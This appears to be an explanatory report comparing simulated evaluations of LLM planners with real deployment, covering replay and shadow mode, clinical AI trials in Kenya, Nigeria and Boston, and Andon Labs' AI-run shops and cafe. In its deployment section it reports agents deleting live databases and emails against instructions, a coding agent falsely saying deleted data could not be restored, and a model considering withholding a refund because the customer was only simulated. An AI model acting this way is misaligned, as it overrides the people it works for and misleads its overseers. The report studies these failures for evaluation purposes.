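Very rare failures seldom appear in a replay. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Replaying the hospital group's whole year of 73,000 requests would have a 7% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a million plans.

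A failure that nobody has listed is even harder to forecast, because the search in step 3 has to find it. When the researchers ran that search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misconduct they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. They consider this limited evidence because it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

Old requests also cannot show what people will ask of a planner with new capabilities. If the next version of the bed planner can order ambulances, coordinators will start sending it new kinds of requests. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to any such jump in capability.

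Replay's most serious omission for a planner is the effect of the planner's own earlier decisions. Suppose the new version tends to put patients in isolation rooms whenever one is free, because those beds are always suitable. Each placement looks fine in the replay, but on the wards the isolation rooms would be full by the afternoon, leaving none for the next infectious patient. The replay misses this shortage because every request in it starts from the hospital state that the old planner's decisions produced. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns of a conversation. That is reassuring for chat, where one person's conversation does not use up anything the next person needs, but it gives the hospital group no reason to skip simulating whole days.

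### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a planner runs on live inputs while people or an older system make the decisions. The hospital group would send each request to the new version as it arrived and store the resulting plan where coordinators couldn't see it. Staff would keep using the current planner.

The planner then receives today's requests and reads the real bed list, including its errors and delays. If the cleaning database times out during the morning rush, the planner has to handle the failure. A replay includes such faults only if somebody recorded or thought to simulate them.

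Shadow mode is slower than replay. The group would wait 150 days for 30,000 plans, and another 150 days after any important change to the planner, whereas replaying 30,000 stored requests might take a day. It therefore makes sense to compare versions by replay and run only the best one in shadow mode. The group could then replay the requests from the shadow run to that version and compare its failure rates in replay and shadow mode. A large difference would reveal a fault in the replay before it affected any patient.

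Tools that change the live system remain a problem in shadow mode. The planner can look up bed 14 but must not book it. If the group blocks the booking, the next query will still show bed 14 as free, and the planner may treat the booking as failed and try again. The group has to end the run at the first booking or simulate everything after it.

Disagreements are also hard to score. If the coordinator chose bed 14 and the shadow planner chose room 9, the records show only how bed 14 turned out. Counting every disagreement as a failure would penalise the planner whenever it was right and the coordinator was wrong. A validator can settle cases where a choice breaks a written rule, and clinicians would have to review a sample of the rest without knowing which choice came from the planner.

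In shadow mode, the old planner's decisions still determine the state of the wards, so the shortage of isolation rooms would again stay hidden. Because nobody sees the new planner's plans, the group also learns nothing about how coordinators would use them. Coordinators might catch a dangerous proposal, or they might approve it because the previous fifty were fine. To find out, the group has to show staff the proposals.

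## Clinical trials as a check on simulated cases

In medicine, researchers have shown staff a language model's proposals and then followed what happened. The planning task is to decide which tests to order, what the diagnosis is and how to treat the patient. In some studies the model writes the plan, and in others it criticises a health worker's draft.

The studies also differ in what they count. They may count process measures, which record what clinicians do or write, such as whether they order the right test, or patient outcomes, such as recovery or admission to hospital. A tool can improve process measures without any detectable effect on outcomes.

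### Examination questions and practice tests

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, but only about 45% to 69% on benchmarks meant to resemble clinical practice. The review concludes that exam scores are misleading evidence of clinical readiness.

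They may be right, but the drop does not measure a sim-to-real gap, which would require testing the same system on the same measure in simulation and in real use. The tasks, the scoring and often the models change between benchmarks, and neither kind of benchmark involves treating anyone. The 60% score from HealthBench, for example, is the share of points that models earned on a scoring guide written by doctors, not the share of patients they diagnosed correctly. Subtracting it from an examination score therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

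Gong and colleagues cite a comparison closer to clinical practice, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the model had to get the information through a conversation. This isolates one difficulty of practice and fits Bean and colleagues' finding that members of the public often leave out information a chatbot needs. But the patients in the conversations were simulated too.

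### Written cases from Kenyan nurses

Three studies of Kenyan primary care move from written cases to real patients. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used cases that 145 nurses based on the patients they see. The researchers sampled 507 of these cases and collected answers from five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, and from 51 Kenyan doctors, just over half of whom had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians then rated the answers on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written them.

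| Average rating (5 is best) | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Few important omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |

The models' lead is large, but part of it may come from giving more thorough written answers. The doctors wrote by hand in a workshop, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per case, while the models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. An experienced doctor might lose marks for leaving out an obvious step that a model would spell out.

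Before the test began, the doctors had also discarded cases that were incomplete or otherwise unsuitable. In a clinic, it is normal for a case to be incomplete at the start of a consultation, and the clinician has to find out the rest. Mwaniki and colleagues therefore conclude that their results justify testing with real patients.

### AI Consult in the clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool works inside the electronic medical record and sends the notes so far to GPT-4o when a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice the clinician can choose to read. A red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they can still ignore the advice.

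From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, which was set aside for learning the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

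Use in the clinics also revealed problems that could not appear in a set of written cases. The tool responded more slowly when many clinicians used it at once, which testing before the rollout had not shown. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. Many left red warnings unresolved. Penda ran the tool in shadow mode for the other half of its clinicians, recording the warnings they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so showing the warnings had made little difference.

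Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Penda also adjusted the prompts in the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout.

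The main weakness of the error rates is that raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, averaging about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it. A note that records more of the examination may earn a better rating even if the patient received the same care, so a general preference for fuller notes could create a false effect. The raters also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. If their disagreement was random, it would tend to hide a real effect.

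Patients reported no clear difference between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' reports are an imperfect measure in any case. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek further care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

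OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employs several of its authors. The Gates Foundation funded the next study of AI Consult, which used a more demanding measure of success.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The physicians who judged these cases did not know which clinicians had the tool.

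Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a difference.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group but only 9% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at that clinic with or without the tool, the raw rates make the tool look worse than it is.

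| | Written cases | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Models with doctors | Clinicians with and without AI Consult | Clinicians with and without AI Consult |
| Model | GPT-4.1, o3 and three others | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
| Encouragement to use the tool | – | Coaching and individual scores | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Ratings of written answers | Errors that doctors found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
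| Result | Models rated higher on most scales | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

The two clinic studies agree more than their main results suggest. In the trial, reviewers of 2,000 visits again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. These clinicians' odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Both studies found better notes but no significant improvement in patients' health. Their conclusions differ mainly because the trial used patients' health as its primary measure.

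The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Suppose instead that failures fell by 13%, the same proportion as treatment errors in the 2025 study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 1.5 × 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, and the 1.5 is the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician. With *p*₁ = 2% and *p*₂ = 1.74%, *n* is about 64,000, or 128,000 patients in all.

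Even a 13% fall may be too much to expect, because many patients in primary care recover whether or not the plan was right. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, gives this explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His co-author Bilal Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

The effect may also have been small because clinicians did not take all of the advice. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought that only 28% of these decisions were clinically justified. Some members of the control group may also have already learned from AI Consult, because the trial began in the same network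 four days after the 2025 study ended.

The safety evidence is reassuring only about common harms. Reviewers attributed none of the hospital admissions or deaths to AI Consult. By the 3/*n* rule, however, zero such events among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate of about one in 1,600, or somewhat higher because patients who share a clinician are not fully independent. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that care with the tool is equally safe. GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one might give better advice, but the advice would help patients only if clinicians followed it.

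### Physicians who examined the same patients

Reviewers who see only the notes cannot know what the health worker missed. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, drafted a plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Because patients received only the physician's care, the study could not measure the effect of either plan on their health.

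The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the tool's feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that figure by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose by about a quarter.

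Laboratory tests provided a check on the plans that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, then counted how many of the patients with each condition would have been tested under the health workers' plans.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Tested under original plan | Tested under revised plan | Change in tests of patients without it |
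|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 fewer |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 13 more |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 23 more |

The feedback prevented some unnecessary malaria tests, but it hardly helped health workers find the patients who were ill. In the one case where a health worker dropped a malaria test that would have been positive, the model's feedback included good advice to confirm a positive result before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria medicine.

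Three academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. In their ratings, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a reduction of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected patients with especially harmful original plans or large changes in rating, so neither figure applies to the clinics as a whole. But the disagreement is a reason to be careful with any result based only on notes, including the error rates in the 2025 Kenyan study.

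Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The academic doctors gave more credit for treating it, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks. The clinic physicians had met the patients, and may have judged that the extra treatment was unlikely to work or was not what the patients had come for. The study does not show who was right, because nobody followed the patients for years.

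Health workers were also poor at separating good advice from bad. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each would bring the plan closer to the physician's or take it further away. Based on their counts, health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that took it further away. This result is a warning to the hospital group, which relies on coordinators to reject unsuitable bed plans.

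### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In its early trials, actors played the patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that AMIE performed as well as or better than primary care physicians in those trials. However, the physicians also had to work by text chat, which put them at a disadvantage.

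In the clinic study, 100 patients in Boston talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk or very distressed, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No physician stopped a conversation, but on three occasions one stepped in with a remark, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

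With no stops in 100 conversations, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the stop rate. This bound applies to a carefully chosen group, since clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Even so, two further patients revealed an excluded concern during the conversation, because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their appointment. A developer who relies on booking records to limit a planner's operating domain should expect some cases from outside it.

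Raters assessed AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans alongside those of the clinicians for the 98 patients who kept their appointments, without knowing which were which. Ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the appropriateness and safety of the treatment plans, but raters considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%.

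The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE could do neither. Many clinicians had also read AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have improved their own plans. It may also have inflated AMIE's measured accuracy, because in about half of the cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test.

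AMIE's treatment plans were, in effect, in shadow mode, because the researchers stored them for rating and never showed them to patients or clinicians. The study therefore supports the claim that AMIE can write plans that experts consider safe, but it did not test what would happen if someone followed them.

AMIE outperformed physicians in the trials with actors but not in the clinic. The difference does not isolate the effect of moving from simulated to real cases, because the clinic study used newer models and the physicians could work normally. Brodeur and colleagues also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the system had become too slow, so the 100 patients did not all use the same version.

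Physicians rated AMIE's conversations more highly than in the earlier trials, but real patients rated them lower than the actors had. Actors with invented illnesses have no private information to protect, whereas fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

### From a correct plan to a better outcome

For a tool that advises people, the expected benefit per patient is roughly

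P(error) × P(correct advice | error) × P(followed | correct advice) × P(harm prevented | followed) − harm from bad advice that people follow

The Kenyan written cases provide evidence on whether a model can give correct advice. The 2025 study of AI Consult measured the combined effect of the first three factors and any new errors, as far as doctors could judge it from notes. It also recorded whether patients said they felt better, but only the 2026 trial made patients' health its main measure, and its result was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. In the Nigerian study, health workers followed bad advice almost as often as good advice, which is a reason not to ignore the last term.

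The hospital group can use invented figures to estimate which part of this it could detect. About 2% of its 73,000 plans a year, or 1,460, involve a patient who needs isolation. Suppose that without the planner, coordinators would put 5% of these patients, or 73, in an unsuitable bed. The planner proposes a suitable bed in 90% of those cases, and coordinators accept 60% of these proposals, which prevents 39 mistakes. But the planner's proposals also lead coordinators to misplace ten patients they would otherwise have placed correctly, so the number of misplaced patients falls from 73 to 44. If one in ten misplaced patients infects somebody else, infections fall from about seven to four.

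Chance could easily produce a fall from seven infections to four, but would rarely produce one from 73 misplaced patients to 44. The group would therefore have to judge the planner mainly by a process measure, the number of misplaced patients. This count is more defensible than ratings of notes, because infection specialists already know that misplacement spreads disease, and a patient's location does not depend on how well anyone describes it. The group would still have to check where patients actually are, because the planner's own proposals determine what appears on the bed list.

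## What deployed systems have shown that tests did not

Once a planner is in everyday use, it encounters situations that nobody thought to test. The people around it learn how it reacts and exploit its weaknesses or work around them. It also accumulates months of messages and half-finished jobs, a longer history than most tests contain. But a deployed system rarely has a control group, so observers cannot tell what would have happened without it. Companies and users choose which failures to publish, and often nobody outside the company knows how many times the planner was used.

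The comparison between simulation and deployment is unusually well documented for vending machines. Andon Labs, which ran the drone test, built a simulated vending business and then put language models in charge of real ones.

### A business with simulated customers

*Vending-Bench*, by the company's founders (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. The model finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a second agent to refill the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, but a formula determines how much customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales by 30%. The formula then adjusts for the weather,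 the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its runs varied widely. In the shortest, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

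### The first real shops

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees messaged the model on Slack and talked it into discount codes, lower prices and free goods. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15. It said it would stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days. Customers in the Vending-Bench simulation could not ask for discounts, so a high score there was no evidence that a model would refuse them.

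The simulation did give some warning of another failure. In the shop, the model invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, promised to deliver products in person wearing a blazer, and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. This resembles the simulated run in which the model tried to contact the FBI. In both cases, a model that had been working for a long time lost track of its situation and then escalated.

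Petersson said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the real world is more complex, but that the biggest difference was that human customers could interact with the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". The article calls the simulated customers AI bots, which makes them sound more lifelike than a formula.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had taken more than $14,000 in sales, but the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says no agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, one agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the promotion's orders.

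In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The scaffold showed the agent only users' names, so it could not tell the copied profile from the real one. No order went through because a person still had to approve purchases. A test with a simulated customer who haggled might have exposed the agent's tendency to give discounts, but to expose this problem, the test would also have had to simulate Slack accounts and allow two users to have the same name.

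Andon Labs reports that people at most sites tried to fool the agents several times a day, and acknowledges that this makes the shops less realistic. An ordinary shop might lose less to manipulation, so results from AI companies' offices may also fail to predict how agents perform elsewhere.

### Later models and stricter procedures

The shop in Anthropic's office improved during 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also changed the scaffold so that the agent could see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before buying. The agent had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes.

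Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models, because the tools and instructions changed during the same months, and Anthropic notes that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. The success did not carry over when the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business was ruined.

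By June 2026, Petersson was saying that the original machine had done so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remark but gives no accounts to support it. The article also describes a new failure. About 25 *Fortune* journalists gave one of the company's agents dozens of requests at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. A sandbox that presents one customer at a time, as τ-bench does, would miss this problem.

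By then, Andon Labs had moved on to harder businesses. In Stockholm, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café and directed its human baristas. After about two weeks, PYMNTS called it a success in the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But the agent had also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). On some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, Petersson blames the ordering problems on the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

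In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) reported that a café managed by Gemini lost 6,000 (currency unstated) over a few months. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini, which had once given a customer a 99% discount, with GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better and was harder to manipulate. However, Gemini had managed the café during the unusual publicity of its launch, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the model alone. GPT-5.5 also made mistakes. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because the café had no sales while it was closed.

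A San Francisco store run by Claude has fared worse. It opened with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months, according to the SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written.

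The store's sales figures also reflect the people who work there. The agent repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back room because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Good staff can hide a planner's errors from anyone who looks only at results. In the hospital group, experienced coordinators might hide the planner's errors until it moved to a site with new staff.

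### Why the profits are not comparable

It is tempting to set the simulated $2,218 beside the real losses and call the difference the sim-to-real gap. But the money figures measure different things:

| | Model | Customers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A formula | Cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices | $500 became $2,218 on average |
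| Anthropic's office, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Employees | The shop's net value | A loss |
| Stockholm café | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | The public | Profit before fixed costs | A loss overall, with better results after the switch |
| San Francisco store | Claude | The public | Money left from the starting fund | $100,000 became $60,000 |

Counting stock at its purchase price makes over-ordering look harmless. Of the ten simulated runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In its most valuable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying new products even though it could have refilled the machine from storage. The café's canned tomatoes would also have counted at full value under this accounting.

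Costs and competition also differed. The office shop paid Andon Labs by the hour for physical work, and it sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it for free. People also stepped in to limit the damage. The agent behind the Happy Hour estimated that its orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 in revenue, but the orders were cancelled before anyone filled them, so there was no real loss.

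A fairer comparison would run the same model in both settings and use a measure that means the same thing in each, such as the share of sales made below cost. The simulation has become more like the real shops. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the benchmark builds on lessons from real deployments, and cites an estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a simulated year. In a competitive version with three newer models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A simulated score this low is at least a reason not to expect good management in a real shop.

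Petersson doubts that any simulation can fully reproduce real customers. He also reports that in one run, Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. As a remedy, he proposes copying a real business with its whole history and simulating only what happens next. He reports that this greatly reduces models' awareness of the simulation, especially in the first few turns.

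Gemini, while running a real radio station, played a song closely associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. Andon Labs then replayed the request 25 times with each of several models to estimate how often they would do the same. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate for the last two could still be as high as about 12%. These rates are per request, and nobody knows how many listeners will make such a request.

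### Software agents on live systems

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

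To catch this failure, a sandbox test would have needed a database that the agent had reason to treat as live and could reach with its development commands. The test would also have needed to introduce the ban on changes early in a long project and check whether the agent still obeyed it much later.

Alexey Grigorev describes a more complicated accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with free courses, and was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up another website on the same cloud infrastructure. His new computer didn't have the file where Terraform, the tool managing the infrastructure, records what it controls, so Terraform created duplicates. While cleaning them up, the agent began using an older copy of the file, which also listed the live course platform. It then ran a command to destroy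 everything in the file, which deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data about a day later.

Deleting the duplicates was a sensible goal, and the command was a legitimate way to do it. The danger came from an outdated file and from two projects sharing the same infrastructure. A sandbox that starts every run with fresh, consistent records, as ThinkingBox does, would reproduce neither condition. The hospital group would face an equivalent danger if a planner cleared "duplicate" bookings using last week's bed list.

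In the third case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete from her real inbox and to wait for her approval. She wrote on X that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its history, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. It started deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer.

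The missing feature here was size. A test inbox with thousands of messages would have forced the agent to compress its history, but a set of records as small as ThinkingBox's might not have. Yue, Lemkin and Grigorev each give one side of what happened, and Yue's explanation is her own interpretation. Still, all three describe an agent with permission to do something irreversible. Removing that permission, or having the software require confirmation, would have prevented the damage.

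### A good average and a closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars use a system built for driving rather than a general language-model planner, but they are a useful comparison because the company knows how far they have driven. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Fortune* reported the figure in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and also reported that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, more than four months after the analysis period ended. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

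Both results can be true. Waymo says the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if they had happened before the analysis ended. Waymo also opened freeways to public riders only in November 2025, which suggests that most of the 270 million miles were on other roads.

Even if every mile had included freeways, an average could hide the problem. Suppose a car meets such a closure once in a million miles and mishandles half of them, and one mistake in a hundred injures somebody. Over 270 million miles, the cars would make 135 mistakes and injure one or two people. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used implies roughly 208 injuries over the same distance, and an 82% reduction would leave 37. One or two more injuries would lower the reduction to about 81%. A regulator who wanted to know whether the cars could handle closures would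 need a count of closures as well as the total mileage.

There is also little data on the rarest outcomes. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles on average. A count of one or two instead of three could easily be due to chance.

### What incident counts leave out

For most software agents, outsiders do not have even a total like Waymo's mileage. The number of published incidents depends on three quantities:

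published incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures published

Suppose that five reports of deleted live databases appear in a year. Each combination below would produce them:

| Sessions in which an agent could delete live data | Share of deletions published | Deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 million | All | 1 in 20 million |
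| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 |

The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest, and we cannot tell from the five reports which is right. Trends in the number of reports are just as ambiguous. If reports double while use quadruples, and the share of failures that are published stays the same, the failure rate has halved. A famous case may also prompt users to publish failures they would previously have kept quiet. Legal duties to report serious incidents can raise the share that becomes known, but calculating a rate still requires a count of uses.

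A sample of ordinary sessions avoids much of this difficulty, because the researcher knows how many sessions there were. Zhang's study of 8,600 coding sessions could therefore give a rate for severe misreporting of success. But it would probably have missed a failure that occurs once in 200,000 sessions, and people often first learn of such failures from incident reports.

The hospital group knows its planner produces 73,000 plans a year, so its main uncertainty is what share of failures staff report. It could estimate that share by checking a random sample of isolation patients in person. If the check found 20 patients in unsuitable beds and staff had reported six of them, the share would be about 30%. Twelve reports in a year would then suggest about 40 misplaced patients, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 100.

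## How regulated fields judge simulation evidence, with a worked assessment

Engineers and regulators relied on simulations of cars, implants and spacecraft long before language models could plan. Their rules share the principle that a developer must show that a simulator is credible for the particular question it will help to answer, with stronger evidence when the decision depends heavily on the simulator or a wrong decision could do serious harm. None of these rules was written for LLM-based planners or sets a pass mark that the hospital group could copy, but the group can borrow the reasoning.

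### Medical devices: stating the question first

The most explicit procedure is in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for companies that use simulations to support a device. It builds on V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. Pras Pathmanathan, a scientist at the FDA, explained the procedure in a webinar in January 2024. Its nine steps amount to this:

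1. **State the question.** It has to be about the real world, and "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load that engineers expect.
2. **State the context of use.** The company describes what the simulation will contribute to the answer, and what will come from laboratory, animal or clinical data.
3. **Assess the risk of relying on the model.** This depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and on what happens to patients if the decision is wrong.
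4. **Plan the evidence.** The company chooses how rigorous each check should be and explains in advance why the plan would be enough. The FDA recommends discussing the plan with the agency at this point.
5. **Carry out the plan and judge the result.** Good execution does not guarantee that the evidence turns out to be sufficient.

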